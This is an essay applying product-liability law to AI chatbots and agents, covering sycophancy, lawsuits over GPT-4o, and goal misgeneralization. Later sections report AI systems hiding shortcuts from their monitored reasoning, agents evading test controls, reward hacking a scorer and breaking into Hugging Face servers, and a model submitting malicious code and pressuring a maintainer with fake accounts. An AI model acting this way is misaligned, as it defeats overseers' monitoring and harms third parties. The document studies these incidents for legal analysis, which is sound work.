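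The closest precedent favours developers. A claimant argued that a maker of latex gloves had not properly controlled the level of proteins in them. A California appeal court ruled that this was not a manufacturing defect, because the maker had processed the gloves exactly as it intended, given what it knew at the time. Evidence about the maker's research efforts, "targets and goals" did not change that. A behavioural specification looks a lot like a set of targets and goals. OpenAI has acknowledged that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may turn out to have flawed values. A claimant could call these statements admissions that the products are out of specification, but a court following the glove case would probably take them as evidence that the developers' specifications state aims.

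Treating published standards as the intended design would also give developers a reason to write vaguer specifications. A developer that promised honesty would face strict liability for every lapse, while a competitor that published nothing would face none.

### When every copy has the flaw

Developers will also point out that all users of a version share the same weights. The court in *Barker* said that comparing units of the same product line cannot identify a design defect. Federal judges now treat this almost as a rule. In a 2016 case against Volkswagen, the judge wrote that plaintiffs who say a defect is common to all the company's models "are by definition alleging a design defect".

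The rule is weaker than it sounds. *Barker* describes a product that differs from the intended result *or* from other units, and section 2(a) does not mention other units. A bakery that puts salt instead of sugar in every cake has departed from its recipe even though all the cakes taste the same. Most of the rulings that Bexis cites also concern prescription drugs and medical devices. California does not allow strict liability claims over the design of those products, which gives patients a strong reason to present a design complaint as a manufacturing complaint, and judges a strong reason to be suspicious. Someone suing an AI developer has less need to do this, because they can plead a design defect openly.

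In September 2025, however, the California judge handling suits over the heartburn drug ranitidine refused to end the manufacturing claims before trial, although the alleged flaw was in every unit (Today's General Counsel, *Zantac Ruling in California Creates “Hybrid Claim”*, 2025). Alexander (2025), who writes for the same blog as Bexis, says that federal law blocked the claimants' design claims and that they had conceded they could not support an ordinary manufacturing claim. The judge let them pursue a "hybrid theory" between the two. Bexis describes the judge's reasoning as "bad results could not have been intended". That reasoning would help a claimant who says training reliably produced a sycophantic model nobody wanted. But it comes from one trial judge, and Bexis makes a strong case that it conflicts with decisions of California's appeal courts.

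### An error in the training run

Claimants have a much stronger case if the training run itself departed from the plan, for example because an engineer loaded the wrong data or applied a penalty to the wrong part of the output. Google disclosed such an error in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which developers read to catch misconduct. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

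Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible during grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the misplaced penalty taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

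The run was small, Google did not use it in any production model, and nobody has alleged an injury. But suppose a developer made the same mistake while training a coding agent, and the agent then skipped a safety check in a hospital's drug-dosing software without mentioning it. The claimant could identify the developer's plan, the departure from it and the effect on the model. Lawyers normally show a manufacturing defect by comparing the defective product with a sound one, and here the comparable run would serve as the sound one.

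The claimant would still have to show that the error changed the product. In a 2021 case over a medical implant, a patient relied on a report in which federal inspectors criticised the maker's checks on its suppliers. The California appeal court found no evidence that a defective implant had left the factory, and no precedent for "substituting a process defect for a product defect". A 2020 federal ruling is a worse obstacle. The implants in that case were allegedly made from materials not meant for human use, but the judge classed even that as a design flaw because it affected the whole product line. Applied to AI, this reasoning would leave almost nothing in the manufacturing category, since a training error affects every copy. The bakery example suggests that this reading of section 2(a) is wrong.

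An error also differs from a decision that turns out badly. The flattering GPT-4o update probably falls under design rather than manufacturing, because developers decide how much weight to give user feedback when they plan a training run.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Many claimants will not know what happened during training. Section 3 of the third Restatement can help them. It lets a jury infer a defect in manufacture or design, without proof of any specific defect, if the incident "was of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and was not solely the result of other causes. This rule, known as the malfunction doctrine, grew out of a negligence rule that goes back to an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

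A federal appeals court narrowed the doctrine in August 2026. Millentine Coates said that the airbags of her Ford Explorer had deployed for no reason on a clear road in the Virgin Islands, making her crash. The programmed module that controlled the airbags had recorded neither the crash nor the deployment. In *Millentine Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, Porter (2026) held for the court that Coates could not use the doctrine because the car and the module were still there to inspect. Her expert had recommended taking the module apart, but nobody had done so. Coates argued that a module without data was equivalent to a destroyed one, but Porter replied that she could still in theory have found the defect. Other courts disagree about whether the product must be lost or destroyed.

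Porter added that Coates would have lost anyway. After 14 years, three owners, more than 93,000 miles and several repairs, she could not show that any defect dated from the original sale. Chatbot users would find this easier to show, because a model's weights do not wear out. A version that was defective when the injury occurred was normally defective at release, unless a change to its instructions or the surrounding software caused the defect.

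But weights also remain on the developer's servers, so under Porter's reasoning the claimant should have them examined. A claimant who cannot get access could cite a Connecticut decision, quoted in Porter, that extends the doctrine to products that are "unavailable or inaccessible". Arguing that neural networks are hard to understand would probably not be enough, since that is close to the argument Coates lost.

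The event must also look like a malfunction. A juror can easily infer that something is wrong with an airbag that inflates on an empty road. An agent that deletes the files it was told to protect is fairly similar. A flattering answer doesn't fit this requirement well, because it looks like a chatbot working normally.

Random variation between a chatbot's replies is a feature of its design rather than a manufacturing defect. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question dangerously once in 10,000 times. A claimant could treat each reply as a unit and compare the dangerous one to a bottle that leaves the plant with a weak seam, which has a manufacturing defect. But the weak bottle is physically different from the others, while the same weights produce both the safe replies and the dangerous one. The developer chose to let the software pick words with some randomness, and every copy has the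 same one-in-10,000 risk. If a million people ask the question, about 100 of them will get the dangerous reply, even though their copies are no worse than anyone else's. Replaying the conversation many times could help measure this design risk.

Treating the reply as the product would also damage the claimant's case on other issues, because the developer could object that the complaint is about words and ideas. Some courts reject the malfunction doctrine when the failure is a known risk of the product. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) discusses one such decision. Developers could argue that chatbot errors are a known risk, since they routinely tell users that chatbots make mistakes.

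States also differ on the doctrine. In *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway*, a 2004 Texas Supreme Court case, Hecht wrote separately that section 3 does not accurately state Texas law. Beglinger (2019) argues that surgical robots need a new doctrine. His example is a patient who sued the maker of the da Vinci robot after his surgeon had to finish the operation with conventional instruments.

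### Courts and scholars on software

Courts have said little about manufacturing defects in software, mainly because they have been reluctant to call software a product. According to Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks*, judges have tended to see software faults as closer to bad service or a breach of contract than to manufacturing or design defects. Software inside a physical product avoids that problem, and Porter applied the ordinary rules to Ford's programmed module. But Coates never identified what was wrong with the module, so Porter had no reason to consider whether a fault in its code would be a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

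Scholars have mostly argued about strict liability in general. Gabison and Xian cite Abraham and Rabin, Buiten, and Sharkey, who support strict product liability for AI failures because the systems are opaque. A related economic argument is that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Users often cannot tell whether an agent is defective, and could not repair it if they knew. But Gabison and Xian also observe that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. They cite Turner for the view that negligence may suit agents better, perhaps with a rule that makes a company liable for its agent as an employer is for an employee.

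The argument from opacity is a good reason to make developers pay for harm that nobody outside the company can explain, but a weaker reason to call the problem a manufacturing defect. A model can be impossible to understand and still be exactly what its training plan was bound to produce. A court that wants to be strict with developers can more naturally use the rules on design defects.

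## Sycophancy as a design defect

When every copy of a model has the same flaw, most manufacturing defect claims fail, but a design defect claim fits well. The claimant can accept that the developer released the model it trained and argue that it should have trained a safer one. For sycophancy, the disputed design choice is usually the reward used to train the model.

### California's two tests

In 1970 Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site. He was lifting lumber on sloping ground when the load began to tip. Co-workers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, falling lumber hit him. His expert said that the loader's base was too narrow and that it needed outriggers, the arms that steady a crane. The maker's experts replied that the loader was unsuited to such steep ground, and that the seat belts Barker wanted would have slowed an operator's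 escape. The jury sided with the maker by 10 votes to 2.

The Supreme Court of California overturned that verdict in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), because the trial judge had told jurors that the loader had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The court replaced that phrase with two alternative tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call "risk-benefit", a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product and its users.

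A claimant who relies on the risk-utility test must prove only that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put this burden on the maker because the maker has most of the technical evidence, and this reason applies even more strongly to a company that keeps its training data and reward models private. Jurors also judge the design with hindsight, so even a careful company can lose.

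Sixteen years later, the court narrowed the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule's ankles broke when another car hit her Camaro and its front wheel tore loose. The court said that drivers can expect a car not to explode at a stoplight, but have "no idea" how its frame should behave in an oblique collision at a disputed speed. The test therefore applies only where users know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. When it applies, the maker cannot defend itself with expert evidence about the design's merits. In all other cases, the jury must weigh the design's risks and benefits. The court still upheld Soule's $1.65 million award because the jury had almost certainly done so.

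The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows the danger of relying on consumer expectations alone. Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in her new Tesla, and her two-year-old son climbed in and drove it into her. Her lawyers dropped the risk-utility test before trial. The court agreed that people may well expect that a toddler can't drive a car, but it held that a surprising injury is not enough, since nearly every injury surprises the person it happens to. Harcourt lost without the jury deciding whether the car was defective.

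A sycophancy claimant can argue that ordinary people are familiar with conversation and don't expect an adviser to praise them for a delusion. *Harcourt* mentions earlier rulings that applied the consumer expectations test to asbestos products, which exposed people to a fatal disease in normal use. A user who becomes ill after months of ordinary chatting could argue that they were also harmed by normal use.

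But the court also listed cases that went the other way, including one about people with allergic or other unusual reactions to a product. A developer will argue that a reply that is harmless to most people is dangerous only to a few, such as someone entering a manic episode. Deciding how a model should balance comfort against correction over hundreds of messages is also much more like judging the Camaro's frame than judging a car that explodes. In most sycophancy cases a judge will probably tell the jury to apply the risk-utility test, so a claimant who pleads only consumer expectations takes the same gamble as Harcourt.

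The risk-utility test has another advantage for claimants. If everyone learns that chatbots flatter, consumers will expect less of them, and a flattering chatbot may then meet their expectations. The court in *Barker* refused to let low public expectations protect a dangerous product.

### The Restatement's alternative design

Under section 2(b) of the third Restatement, the claimant has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that criticising the design isn't enough. In California, a safer alternative is only one factor among several.

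Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, argue that the overwhelming majority of states in practice require an alternative design. They were defending the Restatement they had drafted, but they reviewed the law state by state. They place California and Florida among eleven jurisdictions with two tests, and say that courts there mostly confine the consumer expectations test to obvious malfunctions. They also acknowledge that the Restatement's design rule is a negligence standard. They avoided the word "negligence" because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability.

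On their account, courts compare a product with a safer version of the same product and do not ask whether the whole category does more harm than good. A claimant therefore has to compare a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, and evidence that people would be better off without chatbots won't help.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of how one such comparison arose. On Friday 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

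OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the mechanism. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

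For example, suppose the main signal scores a polite correction 0.3 higher than an agreeable answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 0.5 higher. With the main signal alone, training favours the correction. If the developer adds the thumbs signal at full weight, the agreeable answer leads by 0.2. In the earlier example about antibiotics, a lead of that size raised agreement from 50% to 88% under strong tuning. At half weight, the thumbs signal adds only 0.25, and the correction stays ahead by 0.05. An engineer chooses the weight, so a different weight is an alternative design.

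OpenAI did not catch the problem in its pre-release tests. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to add a sycophancy test and to let behavioural problems block a release.

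A claimant hurt by that update can easily identify an alternative design, because OpenAI already had the earlier version and restored it within about a day. Whether a jury may hear about the withdrawal is a separate question of evidence. But the update was fully live for only a few days, and some of the best-known claims did not arise from it. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the leading suit, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the release. His family can use the episode to show that OpenAI knew how rewards affect flattery, but they cannot offer the restored version as the safer design, because Adam used GPT-4o only before the update.

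### What the complaints say

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that it designed GPT-4o to maximise engagement and make their son psychologically dependent on it, and that conflicting instructions kept the model from detecting the danger he was in. They say safer designs were feasible because OpenAI already used them elsewhere. According to the complaint, ChatGPT reliably refused requests for copyrighted text but did not end conversations about self-harm. They also asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and automatic termination of such conversations.

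Most of these alternatives are guardrails around the model. They might have prevented the death, which is what the law requires, but they would leave the model just as likely to agree with users. That is enough for the Raines, who need only one design that would have saved their son. It is less useful to someone whose chatbot praised a ruinous investment, because a self-harm filter would not have blocked that praise. That person needs an alternative aimed at sycophancy itself, such as putting less weight on user approval or requiring the model to pass a sycophancy test before release.

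Later complaints focus more on sycophancy. Seven suits filed in California in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). One of the three suits that Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026 concerns the death of a 15-year-old. However, the number of suits is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight state attorneys general who sued that month share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical.

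In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied liability. It said Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of the terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Much of this defense concerns causation. It is weaker against the design claim, because California law covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, and it is not unusual for a distressed teenager to confide in a chatbot.

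OpenAI's post on the GPT-4o update is also relevant to foreseeability. The company wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This makes it hard for OpenAI to call such use unforeseeable from May 2025 onward, but for earlier injuries it supports the company's claim that the use was new.

### How common sycophancy is and what it does

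*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026) is the most thorough study of sycophancy in personal advice. It tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and used an AI judge to classify the replies. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault in a quarrel. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

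These percentages leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the act. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, or about 22%. It therefore explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful statement in ten, which is still a lot but is not half. A developer's expert would certainly raise this difference at trial. The researchers consider their measure conservative, because people often read a neutral reply as approval.

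The team then tested how agreement affects people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set to either endorse or disapprove of their actions. The endorsing version agreed about as often as leading commercial models. People who used it rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects there were larger, with belief in being right rising by 62% and 43%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

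The researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so these experiments are good evidence that sycophancy changes judgment. But because there was no neutral version, they do not show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as support.

No one in these experiments suffered the kind of injury a court would compensate. The researchers deliberately chose low-stakes quarrels, and a half-point drop in willingness to apologise is far less serious than a psychotic episode. The studies make it more plausible that a chatbot strengthened a claimant's false belief, but they don't measure the rate of serious harm. A jury weighing risk against utility would want to know that rate above all, and nobody has published a reliable estimate.

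Rathje and colleagues reached compatible results in politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), 3,285 people talked with agreeable or disagreeable chatbots. Brief conversations with agreeable ones made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. The researchers traced this effect to the one-sided facts the chatbots presented, and people's enjoyment mainly to feeling validated. If that holds for personal advice, a developer could restore the missing facts and keep much of what users like.

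### Less sycophantic models

By 2026 developers had shown they could reduce sycophancy considerably. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions than a model it had released that August.

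These are the companies' own tests, and they don't establish how the models behave late in a conversation that has already gone wrong. Anthropic ran a harder test in which its new models took over real conversations where an older model had been sycophantic. Its largest model, Opus 4.5, corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributed Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back. It said users could find this pushback excessive and that it had toned it down in Opus. A risk-utility trial would examine this kind of deliberate trade-off.

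OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can also lower user satisfaction. When GPT-5 replaced the more sycophantic GPT-4o, many users complained that the new model felt cold, and OpenAI restored the old one for paying customers within days. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

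Under the Restatement, the claimant has to look at what the developer could have done when it released the product, so a newer model does not prove that the same design was feasible when an older, harmful one was released. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei et al., 2023) described a training method nine months before GPT-4o came out. The paper shows that developers knew of the problem and of one partial remedy, but it does not show that the remedy would have prevented a particular injury, because it tested simpler models on questions simpler than a long conversation about someone's life.

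### Weighing the risks, with invented figures

A calculation makes it easier to see what the two sides would argue about, though no court requires a jury to do one. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose a change in training would cost the developer $20 million and prevent 10 serious injuries a year, each valued at $5 million. The prevented injuries are worth $50 million, which is $30 million more than the change costs. The change is therefore a reasonable alternative, and a design that omits it is defective.

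Now suppose the retrained model avoids agreement so strongly that it refuses to help some people who need it, and 7 of them come to serious harm. These new injuries cost $35 million, which reduces the net benefit to $15 million. That is less than the $20 million cost, so the alternative fails. It would break even at 6 new injuries.

| Invented case | Injuries avoided | New injuries | Net benefit | Cost | Result |
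|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training, no side effects | 10 | 0 | $50 million | $20 million | Passes |
| New training, refuses some people in need | 10 | 7 | $15 million | $20 million | Fails |
| Lower weight on thumbs-up clicks | 10 | 7 | $15 million | $1 million | Passes |

The last row shows why claimants should look for cheap alternatives. Changing a weight before a training run the developer had already planned costs very little, so the change can pass even if it has the same side effects.

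The result also depends on who has to prove the numbers. If the experts can say only that there would probably be between 4 and 8 new injuries, the evidence may be evenly balanced on whether the $20 million change is worth making. The developer then loses in California because it has the burden of proof, but in a state that follows the Restatement, the claimant has that burden and loses on the same evidence.

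The table leaves out users' lost enjoyment, which a developer would want to include. If 200 million users each lost enjoyment worth 20 cents a year, the total would be $40 million, and even the version with no side effects would fail by $10 million. Whether sycophancy is a defect may therefore depend on how much weight a jury gives to users' enjoyment of it.

### Users like agreement

Users like sycophantic replies. In the *Science* experiments, participants rated them 9–15% higher in quality, and in two of the three experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would come back. OpenAI can point to similar reactions from people who tried its April update. A developer can argue that giving adults conversation they enjoy is a benefit of the product, and that jurors should not substitute their own taste for that of users.

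But people in the study didn't seem to know what they were choosing. They rated sycophantic and critical replies about equally objective (Fortune, 2026), and often described the sycophantic model as "fair" or "honest". Someone who wants an honest second opinion, and believes they are getting one, has not chosen flattery. Their high rating partly results from the fault. This is a good reason to discount the $40 million in the example, but not to ignore it, because some of the pleasure is real and harmless.

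The objection is much stronger when the user has made an informed choice. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would let people choose among several default personalities. If an adult picks a mode that the developer plainly labels as uncritical, the rating reflects what they wanted. Even then, the preference is only one factor to weigh. *Barker* refers to an earlier ruling that a lawn mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though any buyer could see the hole.

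### Warmth and flattery

Developers also argue that a warm manner does people good, and that removing flattery would make the model cold. A lonely or frightened person may stop talking to a chatbot that keeps correcting them, and may then miss its advice to see a doctor. If that happens often, the resulting harm counts among the new injuries caused by removing flattery.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a friendly, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Both depended instead on whether the reply endorsed them. This suggests that a reply can be warm and still disagree, and that such a reply should not have the harmful effect.

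Producing such replies reliably is harder. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that tuning five language models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. The first study changed the tone and kept the verdict fixed, whereas training for warmth changed both. Developers can fairly say that separating tone from verdict takes work. The results for GPT-5 suggest that the work is feasible, and its cost is one of the factors in *Barker*.

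The remaining objection is that nobody can say where support ends and flattery begins. It has some force for personal advice, because no source can settle whether someone was right to stop speaking to a sister the way it can settle a factual question. The standard in the *Science* study came largely from American Reddit users, and people elsewhere may judge family duties differently. A model can also be sycophantic while disagreeing. If a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it has contradicted the user's words but told them what they hoped to hear.

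Jurors can decide whether a design is defective without agreeing on a general definition of sycophancy, though. The jury in Barker's case had to compare the loader that tipped with one that had outriggers. It did not have to say how wide a loader must be. In a sycophancy case, experts can run the claimant's messages many times through the model the developer sold and the proposed alternative, and the jury can compare the replies. If a man asks for comfort after a divorce and both models comfort him, the alternative would have changed nothing and he has no claim. Another claimant might have written that she had not slept for four days and had discovered a secret mission. If the model the developer sold usually congratulates her and the alternative usually asks whether someone can be with her, the jurors can decide which design was safer.

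## Goal misgeneralization as a design defect

Jurors can judge an agent's design much as they would a chatbot's, by comparing what the agent did with what a safer version would have done. California's consumer expectations test may suit some of these cases. A business owner doesn't need technical expertise to expect that an agent asked to repair a login page will leave the customer database alone. But the right behavior for an agent with wide access is a technical question when its task turns out to be impossible, so in many cases a jury would have to weigh the design's risks and benefits instead.

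A claimant who blames goal misgeneralization has an extra difficulty, because several different failures can cause the same damage.

### Four explanations for one deletion

Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a full server, and the agent deletes the company's invoices. The agent may lack skill and have mistaken the invoices for temporary files. A manager may have given it a bad instruction, such as to remove everything more than a year old. It may have learned to hack its reward, because the developer's automatic grader measured only how much space the agent freed, so deleting useful files scored well. Or its goal may have misgeneralized. In that case, the grader correctly penalized the loss of any useful file, but the largest files in every training exercise happened to be junk, so the agent learned to delete the largest files. On this server, those were the invoices.

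An expert can rule out some of these explanations by rebuilding the server and changing one thing at a time. If the agent spares the invoices once they are smaller than the other files, it was probably choosing files by size. But this experiment can't distinguish reward hacking from misgeneralization, because the agent might behave identically in both cases. The difference is in what the grader rewarded, and normally only the developer has a record of that.

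An agent's description of itself is weak evidence of how it will behave. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate their own characters, then compared the ratings with developers' documents and known failures. They concluded that failures in agents contradict the obedience in the models' self-ratings, and they advise treating these ratings as products of training, not as neutral measurements.

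Claimants can often win without establishing why a product behaves as it does, because California's two design tests and the Restatement's test don't mention the cause. The cause matters most when the claimant has to propose a safer design, because each explanation suggests a different change.

| Explanation | Supporting evidence | Change it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The agent makes similar mistakes on easy tasks | Better training, or a narrower range of uses |
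| Bad instruction | A clearer instruction prevents the deletion | Questions to the user before risky steps |
| Reward hacking | The grader gave high marks for the same behaviour | A better grader |
| Goal misgeneralization | The grader was right, but the training cases never separated the two goals | More varied training |

If the agent had needed a person's approval for each permanent deletion, someone could have saved the invoices in all four cases. A claimant who proposes that safeguard does not have to resolve the experts' disagreement about the agent's goal, but would have to show what was wrong with the training if they proposed retraining instead.

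In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest that courts treat an AI system's observable goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. They aim to trace harm back to the people who made the relevant choices without treating the AI as a legal person. Evidence of goal-directedness would help a claimant show that an AI agent's conduct was more than a mistake, but it adds little to a strict liability claim because the claimant does not have to prove intent. Evidence about the safety architecture is more useful in such a claim, since the claimant could propose a missing safeguard as a safer design.

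### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The tests used reduced safeguards and gave the models no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

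The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. OpenAI says attempts to cheat by looking up solutions were "a primary driver" of the incident and classes them as reward hacking. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently examined about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

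Reward hacking describes only part of this behavior. It should raise an agent's score, but these agents gained nothing by breaking into Hugging Face. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, and they continued because they believed the scorer would reject an answer found that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The cheating habit seems to have come from training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and OpenAI says the training then reinforced this. If so, the reward was wrong in some training cases, and the cheating was not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense.

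The unauthorised communication is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a shared task using a collaboration tool. It believes that agents without the tool began collaborating through side channels because of "generalization from multi-agent training". If the reward in that training was correct, the agents learned to pool their work with others even without permission, which OpenAI did not want. But severe forms of this communication also became more common during a training run, so rewards may have been reinforcing it by then.

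The test also contributed. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Telling an agent to solve a problem that may have no solution is a kind of bad instruction, particularly if the agent has not learned when to give up. An expert could reasonably apply three of the four explanations to the same incident, so a claimant would do better to concentrate on the missing safeguards.

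Hugging Face would still struggle to bring a product liability claim, although being a bystander is less of an obstacle than it may seem. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's supreme court let people injured by someone else's defective car sue the manufacturer in strict liability. The court thought bystanders deserved even more protection than buyers, who at least have a chance to inspect the product. The consumer expectations test is awkward to apply to Hugging Face, which was not using the agents, but the company could rely on the risk-utility test.

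Distribution is the larger obstacle, because the agents escaped during internal tests. OpenAI (2026) described the main model as a research prototype "never intended for public release". Greenblatt estimated that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Even if customers were already using that model, the copies that entered Hugging Face's systems were running in OpenAI's own tests.

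### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident that month with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and the test ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm, so there may be no injury for a court to compensate. But the later investigations make the incident one of the best sources of evidence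 on attribution.

At first, a bad instruction seemed to explain the behaviour well. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and had not thought models with alignment training needed explicit limits. The Record quotes AISI's admission that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments that tested this explanation. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model resume its task, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the situation.

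After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even after 16 edits, it attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model could therefore recognise the harm. The evidence on whether bad instructions were to blame is more mixed. An explicit prohibition reduced attacks from 100% to 12%, so AISI's failure to give one probably mattered a lot. But a customer would hardly expect an agent that had read the prohibition to attack a stranger even one time in eight. Such a prohibition would normally appear in the user's or developer's instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

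The model also gave poor reasons for its conduct. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use those files too. Every reason the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning".

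Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. That would be close to goal misgeneralization, because the model would have learned to describe harm correctly without learning to avoid causing it. But the same behaviour could be reward hacking, if training rewarded the model for finishing long tasks by any means. Goal misgeneralization is a reasonable hypothesis, but the researchers say they would need detailed information about the training to settle the matter.

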